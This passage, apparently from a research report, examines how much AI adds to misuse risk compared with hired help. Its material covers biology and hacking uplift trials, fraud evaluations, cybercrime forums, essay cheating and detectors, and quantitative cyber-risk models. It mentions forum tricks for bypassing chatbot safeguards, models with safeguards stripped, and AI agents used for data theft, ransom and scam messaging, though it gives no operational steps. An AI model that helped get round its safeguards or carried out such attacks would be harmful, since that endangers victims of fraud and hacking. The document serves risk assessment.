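Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice and novices couldn't tell. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, examined one of the core tasks, which participants had to plan before doing any work by hand. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But according to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 ended up using a plan that could have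 worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the people who planned correctly may have been more able in other ways. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial today might well find a larger effect.

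AI has helped novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on difficult biology questions and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts were at a disadvantage because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability.

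*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain in ordinary work. In a field experiment with 673 trainee IT workers in Germany, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks that the trainees' courses had not covered. Here AI let people do things beyond their training, but the tasks were harmless and the trainees already knew something about the field.

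The Active Site trial ruled out human help. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let the control group read online forums but not post on them. Its result is the gain over a novice working alone. That is close to the right baseline for somebody who wants to make a weapon and can't find a willing expert. But a person can learn many basic laboratory skills in an ordinary course or from a colleague who knows nothing about the plan. Someone with that teaching would start from a higher baseline, so AI might add less.

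Researchers also disagree about how much people's lack of experience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this protection, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. If they are right, better AI advice matters less as a source of skill, but the baseline risk is higher than many people assume.

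Even a large gain in skill would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI. That is an informed guess, but a smaller increase makes sense, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

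### Fraud: advice and labor

The AI Security Institute has also studied fraud, this time without human participants. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 prompts covering a crime from planning to expansion. Some stated the criminal purpose openly, and others disguised it, for example as research for a talk on security.

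Another model graded the answers on two six-point scales, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. The first scale measures whether an answer is ready to use. On that scale, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6 percent scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. The second scale measures whether an answer goes beyond a basic web search, and 67.5 percent scored 1 or 2.

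These averages understate what a determined criminal could get, because a criminal can choose the most helpful model. Models modified to remove their safeguards gave ready-to-use answers 22.5 percent of the time. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes that safety training explained the differences in helpfulness, since larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to fraudsters.

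The baseline was an expert estimate of what a web search would provide, and it didn't include hired help. That is reasonable for a lone beginner who wants advice, but a romance scam takes weeks of friendly messages, and the criminal mostly needs somebody to write them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds where crime syndicates run these scams with human staff. The study also compared an AI with a human operator over seven days of conversation with people who didn't expect to be talking to a machine, and found that AI could pass convincingly as a person. Existing safeguards didn't prevent this, because supportive conversation looks harmless by itself.

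A syndicate with a building full of staff doesn't need AI for this skill. Like the phishing experiment, the comparison suggests that AI's main contribution to organized fraud is cheaper labor. But the same AI could do the work of a staff that someone working alone could never have hired.

### What low-skilled offenders did in practice

To find out what offenders do with AI outside experiments, Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 AI-related discussions dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and analyzed 3,203 of them closely. They later added data up to July 2026.

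Hughes and colleagues found a great deal of interest but little success. Several sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent developers of one of these products eventually admitted that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known trick for bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards.

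People who could already program got more out of AI, mostly by using it to save time on routine code. Beginners again had trouble judging the result. They often lacked the knowledge to see which part of a program had gone wrong, or to explain the problem to the chatbot. This matters more for programs than for essays, because a flawed program may not run at all, while a student can still pass with a flawed essay.

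Ready-made scripts and services also reduced beginners' need for AI. They were cheap or free, and they worked better than what a beginner could get from a chatbot. In the formula above, *h* was high and *p*(hire) was greater than *p*(AI), so AI added little. Many newcomers wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot was a poor substitute for that company.

Offenders found more use for AI in work that was already repetitive, such as running fake social media accounts, filling websites with text to attract advertising and chatting with the targets of romance scams. These activities require persistence and organization more than technical skill. Offenders reported that they still had to do a lot of editing and supervising by hand. Some also complained of losing victims to chatbots that offered romance directly.

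In early 2026, forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate developers were doing. Hughes and colleagues still found many complaints from newcomers who couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished software with AI but couldn't make money from it. In one typical discussion of personal finances, members mentioned supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs.

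The models' safeguards seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum members found them increasingly hard to get around, and a new trick usually worked for only a few days to a week. Members could avoid this problem by running models on their own computers, but they found those models slower and less capable. Many casual criminals apparently gave up, though a determined one can put up with these inconveniences.

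Public forums don't show everything, because organized groups and government hackers talk in private and someone with a profitable method has good reason not to advertise it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would have brought its inventor money and status, so they would have expected a market in AI hacking tools to appear, but they found no serious ones for sale. This argument is good for tools that take effort to build but weaker for anything a mainstream product already does. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. A beginner who can get an attack from Claude Code doesn't need to buy a tool from another criminal and has no reason to post about it.

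### Why experiments and forums may disagree

The two kinds of evidence mostly agree for 2025. Novices with chatbots gained little on complete cyberattacks in RAND's trial, and beginners on the forums also gained little. The evidence diverges in 2026, when AI agents solved all of RAND's challenges but Hughes and colleagues still saw no major disruption of hacking by July.

Timing may explain part of this. Criminals, like businesses, take time to learn how to use a new tool, and the forum data end about five months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Sperisen and colleagues tested. If timing is the main reason, later data should show more beginners carrying out attacks that once took an expert.

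A lack of technical skill may also not have held most offenders back. Hughes and colleagues argue that such skill matters only marginally in modern cybercrime, where success depends more on managing customers, avoiding bans and collecting the money. An AI that can break into a computer doesn't remove these obstacles. A quantitative model of cyber risk therefore needs other inputs besides completion rates from experiments.

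Experiments also make some things easier than they are in real life. RAND's participants had a clear objective and a target that nobody was defending. Active Site's participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. They also earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, whereas somebody acting alone might give up after the first failure.

In other ways, experiments may make AI look less useful than it is. A researcher on the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photo might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Outside the trial, people can build tools that make a model easier to use. The trial took a team of four more than a year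 and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so its results were already becoming outdated when they were published.

Forum evidence is most useful where criminals have a busy market, because it covers the scripts and services that experiments leave out. Mass-casualty weapons have no comparable market to observe, so researchers must rely much more on experiments. Fortunately, a control group working alone is a more realistic baseline for these weapons than for ordinary hacking or fraud.

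## Detection and deterrence: whether hired people or AI are easier to catch

A free essay is no bargain if it gets the student expelled. The formula for the cost of a usable output left out this risk, but we can put it in dollars too:

*expected punishment = probability that the university catches and punishes the student × cost of the penalty to the student*

Suppose, as an invented example, that the penalty is repeating a year, which would cost a student $20,000 in fees and lost earnings. A hired writer charges $63 and a chatbot is free, but the chance of punishment is 1 in 200 with the writer and 1 in 50 with the chatbot. The expected penalty is then $100 for the writer's essay and $400 for the chatbot's. Even with the fee added, the writer's essay has an expected cost of $163, less than half that of the chatbot's. With a penalty this large, an extra risk of about 0.3 percentage points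 would cancel out the $63 saved by using the chatbot.

Students seem to think about punishment. Bretag's *Good practice note* (2017), written for TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, cites several studies in which students gave fear of being caught and punished as their main reason for not cheating. But that fear depends on the risk students perceive, which may be far from the actual risk.

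A student who cheats is punished only if a marker suspects the essay and reports it, and the university then finds enough evidence. If markers suspect half of all dishonest essays and report a third of those, and the university can prove half of the reported cases, only one dishonest essay in twelve leads to punishment. Dawson, a researcher at Deakin University, says in the Times Higher Education article *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* that academics often drop accusations of contract cheating because pursuing them is too hard and takes too long.

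### Traces and witnesses

Hiring somebody creates evidence that the student can't control. In February 2023, a student at Liverpool John Moores University gave a manager in the computer forensics department a USB stick of coursework that he said was his own. The manager ran a routine check and found that another man had used the stick before, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for online exam fraud that made him thousands of pounds*. The stick also held spreadsheets of other students' modules, deadlines and passwords. Police searched the man's home and bank accounts and came to suspect he had worked for 124 students around the world. In June 2026, a court jailed him for three years.

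A marker reading any one of those students' essays might not have noticed anything wrong. When a student hires a writer, the risk of being caught depends partly on how careful the writer and the other customers are.

A hired writer also knows about the cheating and can refuse the job, report the student or threaten to. Gaumann and Veale (2024), in *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, note that essay mills have occasionally blackmailed their customers, and expect the lack of this risk to draw students to AI. But writers have reasons not to report customers, since doing so would end their income and, in England, could mean confessing to a crime.

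A student who uses a chatbot instead of a hired writer doesn't risk being blackmailed by the writer, and a free chatbot leaves no payment record. But the company that runs the chatbot can log conversations, train the model to refuse certain requests and ban users. According to Gaumann and Veale, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited academic dishonesty. That rule probably prevents little cheating, because a request for an essay on inflation looks the same whether the student plans to learn from it or submit it. Students can also download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company can see what they ask or cut them off.

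| | Hired person | Company's chatbot | Model on the student's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Usually | Only for a paid account | None |
| Record of messages | With the writer or essay mill | With the company | Only on the computer |
| Who can stop the work | The writer | The company | Nobody else |
| Who could report the student | The writer, the mill or another customer | The company, in principle | Nobody else |

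A university can rarely get at most of these records unless it already suspects the student. What it always has is the essay.

### Markers looking for bought essays

Essay mills often advertise their work as undetectable. To test this, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith paid seven experienced markers to read the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which came from essay mills. The markers knew they were looking for contract cheating. They caught 62 percent of the bought work and cleared 96 percent of the real work. Because there were so few markers, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate was wide, from 46 to 76 percent.

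Dawson and Sutherland-Smith recruited 15 markers in four subjects for a larger study, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). Each marker judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones, then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 more. In the workshop, markers debated four of the assignments that had fooled them most often, learned which ones came from essay mills and drew up a list of warning signs.

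The last row of the table, calculated from the study's results, shows how often a suspicion would be correct if 2 percent of assignments were bought. That rate is much closer to the survey estimates than the study's 30 percent.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bought work caught | 58% | 82% |
| Real work wrongly suspected | 17% | 13% |
| Suspicions that were correct | 59% | 73% |
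| Suspicions that would be correct if 2% were bought | 7% | 11% |

The improvement in catching bought work was statistically significant, while the fall in false suspicions was not. No comparison group did the second round without the workshop, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that among 1,000 assignments, trained markers would catch about 16 of the 20 bought ones but wrongly suspect 127 honest students. Markers who expect little cheating would presumably suspect fewer people, but they would also catch fewer cheats.

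Some bought essays contain clues that the student didn't write them. Deakin University (2018) advises markers to look for theory from the wrong discipline, such as medical theories of development in an essay that should have used psychological ones. But markers have to be suspicious to look for such clues, and normally they aren't. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe two small studies in which nobody had told the markers about contract cheating. In one, by Lines, most of 26 bought history assignments passed. In the other, by Medway and colleagues, ten markers read two bought assignments and didn't detect them.

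### Markers and AI exam answers

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues ran a similar test with AI at the University of Reading, described in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). In summer 2023, they used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 sets of unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams in five modules. The markers had guidance on spotting misconduct and often discussed ChatGPT among themselves, but they didn't know about the study and had no official AI detector.

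Markers flagged only four of the 63 submissions (6 percent) and mentioned AI in two of those cases. All four were sets of short answers. None of the 17 longer essays raised concerns, even though the submission system compared them with a large database of existing texts. Such software looks for copied passages, which work written by a chatbot or a ghostwriter need not contain.

The AI submissions also scored about half a grade boundary higher on average than real students' work, and only 16 percent of student submissions scored above the AI median. The exception was the final-year module, where AI did worse than most students, but Scarfe and colleagues submitted only three AI essays there.

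The untrained Australian markers who caught 58 percent of bought work knew that some of the work was bought, while the Reading markers who caught this 6 percent were doing their ordinary jobs. The difference between the two rates therefore does not show that AI is much harder to spot than a ghostwriter. A fairer comparison is with the studies by Lines and by Medway and colleagues, in which unsuspecting markers also missed nearly everything. On this evidence, a student in 2023 ran little risk of being caught by a marker either way, and the main advantage of AI was that there was no ghostwriter who could expose the student.

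### Software that recognizes AI text

Early AI detectors worked poorly. Scarfe and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew its own detector after it identified only 26 percent of AI text, and that some detectors were more likely to flag honest work by non-native English speakers. They expected AI text to become even harder to detect as models improved.

For text that nobody has tried to disguise, the opposite happened. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents, including student essays, news articles and fiction. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, each recognized 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but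 in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 scientific abstracts.

If a university received 10,000 essays and AI had written 1,000 of them, a detector with these error rates would catch 970 and wrongly accuse about one honest student. Trained markers, if they did as well as they did with bought work, would catch 820 and wrongly suspect 1,170. Automated detection is also cheap. Desai and colleagues found that checking a document cost about 38 cents with Pangram and 3 cents with one of OpenAI's models.

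Detectors do worse when a person and an AI have both contributed. When AI rewrote human-written abstracts, the detector Pangram labeled between 26.5 percent (in the social sciences) and 45.2 percent (in the health sciences) of the results as fully human, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. Many of these misses matter less for cheating, because the underlying work was the author's own. The share that Pangram missed also depended strongly on the version of the model used, so a university can't assume that a detector it tested last year works equally well on this year's chatbots.

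A student can also take the whole argument from a chatbot and write it up in their own words. Ordinary detectors will correctly classify the text as human-written. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who came up with a text's ideas, separately from who wrote it. In a small sample of texts that people had written from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98 percent of the time, while other leading commercial models did so 30 to 80 percent of the time. If universities could rely on such judgments, they could catch students whom ordinary detectors would miss, but even a correct judgment would be hard to prove to a misconduct panel.

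None of this catches a ghostwriter who doesn't use AI. Desai and colleagues found that models can often name the person who wrote a text, but only if that person has published a lot online. One leading model named none of the authors of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it, so it would have little chance of naming an undergraduate in Nairobi who writes essays for hire. Unedited AI work is now easier to catch than unedited work by a hired person, provided the university uses a good detector.

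### From a flag to a punishment

Many universities don't want AI detectors. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (October 2026) reported on US universities turning away from them, just as their measured accuracy had become very high.

Vendors advertise AI detectors as up to 99.98 percent accurate, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), but how many honest students a university accuses depends on how it uses the results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, so any essays they flagged were almost certainly false alarms. Both produced very few when only the label "AI" counted. For one of them, GPTZero, the false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels also counted and the required confidence was lower.

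False alarms also add up, because students submit many essays. Suppose a student writes 40 during a degree. If the detector wrongly flags one honest essay in 10,000, the chance of at least one false accusation is 0.4 percent. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the chance is 33 percent. Both figures assume that errors fall at random. If the detector is more likely to flag a particular style of writing, fewer students will face false accusations, but those who write in that style will face them repeatedly.

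An accusation can do harm even if the accused is later cleared. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and the magazine that had published the story asked Claude whether this was true. The organizers cleared the author, but only after a public controversy. A student has less chance to mount a public defense and can't easily prove that they wrote something alone.

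Even a correct flag may not be enough to punish a student. It shows that AI probably wrote some of the text, but the student may have had permission to use it. A payment to an essay mill is much harder to explain, so a receipt can be stronger evidence than a detector score of 99 percent.

Students can also try to disguise AI text. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, describes a wave of tools that do this, which sellers promote to students on TikTok and YouTube. Some companies sell both detection and writing tools. Constantin says that the disguises now beat the detectors. This is consistent with the near-perfect results above, which were for undisguised text written entirely by AI, but it means that detectors will mostly catch careless students. Students who instead hire one of the Kenyan writers who now edit AI text must again make a payment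 and involve a witness, both of which AI had made unnecessary.

Students who cheat also risk being caught long after they get their grade. If a university keeps its students' essays, it can check them again with better software, and a GPT-4 essay that passed in 2023 might not pass today. Essay mill customers face a similar risk, because a seller's records can come to light years later.

### Laws against essay mills

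Governments have tried to deter the sellers instead. England's 2022 ban covers both selling essays to students and advertising them, but buying one is not an offence. After the ban became law, a minister wrote to ask internet platforms to help keep the advertisements offline, according to Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022).

Few people expected the law to lead to many trials. In 2019, the government had said that countries with similar laws seemed to have had limited success in prosecuting anyone (Parallel Parliament, *Students*, 2019). Tom Yates of the Quality Assurance Agency told Times Higher Education that the law would help mainly by stopping companies from advertising and taking away students' excuse that buying essays wasn't illegal.

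He was right about the trials, as Gaumann and Veale found no enforcement by the CPS, and the later BBC report that Carrigan quotes found no court cases either. Even the Liverpool ghostwriter was charged with fraud, unauthorized computer access and money laundering rather than the essay-mill offence. One likely reason is that the offence carries only a fine.

Australia has done more, mostly by blocking websites. Its regulator, TEQSA, has a dedicated budget for this work. Gaumann and Veale report that in 2022 TEQSA monitored about 600 sites and blocked 40, which had been getting about half a million visits a month. It first used a court order, then agreed with the country's main internet providers on a procedure for blocking sites without going to court. Blocked companies can move to a new web address, so they lose fewer customers than the lost visits suggest. Still, a student who was only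 curious may not look for the new site.

Laws like these can increase the calculated marginal risk of AI. In the worked example at the start, students handed in 30 dishonest essays without chatbots and 105 with them, so AI added 75. If a ban would have cut the 30 to 20 in a world without AI, but students with chatbots still hand in 105, AI now adds 85, because it has cancelled the reduction of 10 that the ban would have achieved.

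### Whether the laws apply to AI companies

A chatbot that writes an essay for a paying student does much the same thing as an essay mill, so Gaumann and Veale ask whether its provider is committing the same crime. That depends mostly on what prosecutors have to prove about the provider's state of mind.

New Zealand law requires proof that the provider intended to give a student an unfair advantage, which is difficult to show for a general-purpose chatbot. Austria and several US states require only that the provider knew, or should have known, that the student would submit the work. A high price can be evidence of that knowledge, because somebody who pays hundreds of dollars for an essay probably plans to hand it in, while a free answer from a chatbot could be for anything.

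England's offence requires neither intent nor knowledge. It covers material that a student could use to complete all or part of an assignment, if it is provided in connection with that assignment. Material that is already generally available is exempt, but Gaumann and Veale argue that this exception doesn't protect a chatbot, because it writes something new each time. Offering the chatbot for free might not protect the company either, since it still runs the chatbot as part of a business. They conclude that general-purpose AI providers could fall under the laws of both England and Australia.

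A provider in England could defend itself by proving that it couldn't have known, even with reasonable diligence, that the student would misuse the material. Forbidding cheating in its terms of use isn't enough by itself. The defense seems fairly strong for a company that answers large numbers of ordinary questions, and weaker if the user has pasted in an assignment with a deadline and a word limit. No court has decided the question, and a prosecution looks unlikely. The offense also has to take place in England or Wales, while most of the big AI companies are in the United States. Blocking a chatbot that millions of people use for legitimate work would be politically difficult.

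The laws apply much more clearly to companies that advertise AI essays to students. In 2023, Gaumann and Veale found many such services, often simple websites built on a large company's model. Platforms that carry the advertisements can become liable once somebody notifies them, and the AI company can cut off a service that breaks its terms. This could make the services harder to find, but an ordinary chatbot can do almost everything they offer.

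### How detection changes the estimate

For essays, accounting for detection usually lowers a survey-based estimate of AI's marginal risk only slightly. Students who say they submitted AI text did so despite the risk of punishment, so the survey figures already reflect deterrence, and subtracting it again would count it twice. Only the harm from essays that universities catch and punish still needs to be subtracted.

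In the worked example, chatbots wrote 100 of the 105 dishonest essays. If markers catch six of those 100, the same rate as at Reading, and none of the essays written by people, the marginal risk falls from 75 to 69. Suppose instead that the university runs a detector that recognizes 97 percent of undisguised AI text, half of the students who use chatbots disguise the text successfully, and one flag in three leads to a punishment. About 16 of the 100 essays then lead to a punishment, and the marginal risk falls from 75 to 59. Of the other 84, the detector misses about 52, nearly all because students disguised them, and flags about 32 that go unpunished.

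If students believe that a chatbot is safer than a stranger who could blackmail them, a forecast based only on the fall in price will underestimate how many will cheat. Good detectors could reverse this effect, but only if students believe that the university uses them and acts on the results.

These conclusions may not hold for other kinds of misuse. Teachers care who wrote an essay, but the target of a phishing email only needs to know that it is a fraud. Police often find fraudsters by tracing payments, which works the same way whether a person or AI wrote the email. If AI doesn't change the chance of getting caught, detection makes little difference to the comparison between AI and hired people.

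Replacing a person with AI removes a possible witness, which can matter far more for a crime serious enough that accomplices might go to the police than it does for essays. Suppose a plot needs five people and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If AI replaces three of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. But if the AI company has a 30 percent chance of noticing and reporting the plot, the total rises to 43 percent, slightly more than with five people. If the plotters run the same model on their own computer, the chance stays at 19 percent.

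## Combining the parts into one estimate

Cost, scale, skill and detection all affect the same product:

*expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The marginal risk is the value of this product with AI minus its value without AI. Cheaper help attracts more people and lets each of them try more often. Help that adds skill also attracts people and makes their attempts more likely to succeed. A higher chance of getting caught deters some people and stops some attempts.

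Because the terms multiply, several modest changes can combine into a large one. If AI doubles the number of people who try, leads each of them to try 1.5 times as often and raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, harm rises 4.5-fold, even if each success does no more damage than before. A study that measured only the success rate would find only a 1.5-fold increase.

The difference between the two totals can sometimes be estimated directly, without estimating either total. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing the outputs of the old and new systems when an organization replaces a human process with AI, because organizations rarely measure how often their existing processes go wrong. This can work if AI takes over from one of two people who score grant applications, since the number of applications stays the same. With misuse, though, the number of attempts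 may change more than anything else, and comparing a ghostwriter's essay with a chatbot's won't show that.

### Six steps before the arithmetic

Kapoor and colleagues' six steps cover what an analyst needs to find out before filling in any numbers. The researchers adapted the steps from threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They designed the steps for open models, but the steps work for any AI system.

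| Step | What to find out | For essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the AI, how, and with what resources | Students who submit a chatbot's text as their own |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without the AI | Essays from friends, paid writers and websites |
| 3. Existing defenses | What already limits the harm | Markers, penalties, bans on essay mills |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the AI adds, given steps 2 and 3 | Surveys and grades from before and after ChatGPT |
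| 5. Ease of defending | What new defenses could do | AI detectors, supervised exams |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the answer wrong | Students may lie, or may have had permission |

Existing defenses matter because some, such as phishing filters, work as well against AI misuse as against human misuse. The estimate should count new defenses in a separate step because they take time and money to build. The marginal risk may therefore be high at first and fall later.

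Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six were incomplete. Four had no evidence of marginal risk, including Musser's study of propaganda, which estimates savings for propagandists rather than added harm to the public. An incomplete study can still be right about what it covers, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that it can't show on its own that AI has increased the risk to society. They also think the debate had been so heated because researchers were covering different steps and making different assumptions.

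More evidence has appeared since 2024. For example, Aguirre and colleagues designed a RAND trial to measure what AI adds for would-be hackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now asks AI companies in its guidance to describe specific attackers, methods and impacts, and to identify the stages of an attack where AI would help most.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through all six steps for two cases. In one, they judged that using open models to find security flaws in software added little risk, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws. They stated their assumptions, including that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

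That assumption now needs checking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI system that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Whether such systems help attackers or defenders more depends on who finds each flaw first and how quickly people install the fix. Because Kapoor and colleagues wrote their assumptions down, readers can easily see which part of their 2024 judgment to revisit.

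The six steps don't produce a number, weigh the harm against the benefits of releasing a model, or cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### Whether bad actors will use the system

An AI system that could help with a crime adds no harm if criminals don't use it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence on such misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

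Plausibility means that the system can do the harmful task at least once. Companies usually test this by "red-teaming", in which people try to misuse the system before its release. One success is enough to show plausibility, but testers can't rule it out by failing, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked.

Performance means how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task compared with the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry include people among these alternatives, from a single expert with specialized software to a large team. They describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but the researchers had not checked whether the students could have done as well with Google, so the exercise was only evidence that such misuse was plausible.

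In an experiment that Goldstein and Sastry also describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. Legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. Somebody who wanted to fake public support for a policy could therefore replace human letter writers with AI and get almost as many replies.

Observed use means who misuses the system in practice, for what, and how often. Predictions about this can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US officials worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

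Two cases from 2025 show why it matters who uses the AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The second case involved more automation, but a state can employ skilled hackers, so AI may mainly have made the campaign faster and larger. The criminal probably could not have done the same work alone, and hiring people who could would have been expensive. AI may therefore have added more to the criminal's smaller operation, compared with what would have happened without it.

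AI companies can find such cases by monitoring their own systems. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a year of Anthropic's investigations to classify real attacks by technique. But this monitoring misses the misuse of models that people run on their own computers, and the most careful criminals are the least likely to appear in anyone's records. A lack of observed cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare, and even weaker evidence that it will be rare with next year's models.

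### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has tried to quantify the whole chain from an AI system's abilities to the damage it causes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with a scenario defined by its attacker, target and method. Their example attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they select a few that are realistic and represent many others. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

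Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, using the four terms in the product above. The figures come from past attacks, and a cybersecurity expert reviews them. To test this review, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model. The reviewer objected to all three.

This baseline draws on records of real attacks, so it includes many attackers who had help from other people, such as those in one scenario who buy stolen passwords. It is therefore a better baseline for comparing AI with hired help than a control group of novices working alone.

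Next, Murray and colleagues break the attack into steps. If the attacker has to complete every step, the probabilities multiply. For example, three steps with success rates of 80, 50 and 50 percent give a 20 percent overall chance of success. If AI raises one of the 50 percent rates to 75 percent, the overall chance rises to 30 percent. If either of two independent methods can complete a step, the attacker fails at that step only when both methods fail, so two methods that each work half the time give a 75 percent chance of completing it.

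No record shows how much a new AI system will help with each step, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. They show each expert a task from a standard test of hacking ability and ask how likely the attacker would be to succeed with an AI that could do that task but nothing much harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and can revise them.

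The final step uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the total. A computer picks a value for each term from the experts' ranges, multiplies the terms, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible totals, which supports claims such as "there is a 10 percent chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

Suppose we are 90 percent sure that each of the four terms is between half and double our best guess. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90 percent range for the product of the terms runs from about a quarter to four times the best guess. The range is wider if the errors tend to go in the same direction, for example because the same expert is too optimistic about everything. It is then closer to a factor of 16 either way, which is how far off the product would be if every term were off by a factor of two in the same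 direction.

### What the models found

The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, expected damage was higher than the baseline with the best AI systems available in late 2025. None of the four terms explained most of the increase across the scenarios. In some, AI increased expected damage mainly by raising attackers' chance of success, and in others by increasing the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

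The other two scenarios, spying by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, showed a decrease, but this is partly an artifact of how the estimates were made. Each human expert had to make about 50 estimates per scenario, so Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios and had a language model simulate experts for the rest. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average even where they thought AI made little difference.

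For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. There were only nine human experts, and they disagreed with each other. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they publish mainly so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

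The models also leave out some connections between the terms. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people should want to try, but Murray and colleagues estimated the two separately. Steps can also be connected. If half of attackers succeed at each of two steps, 25 percent complete both when the steps are unrelated, but 50 percent do when the same skilled half succeed at both.

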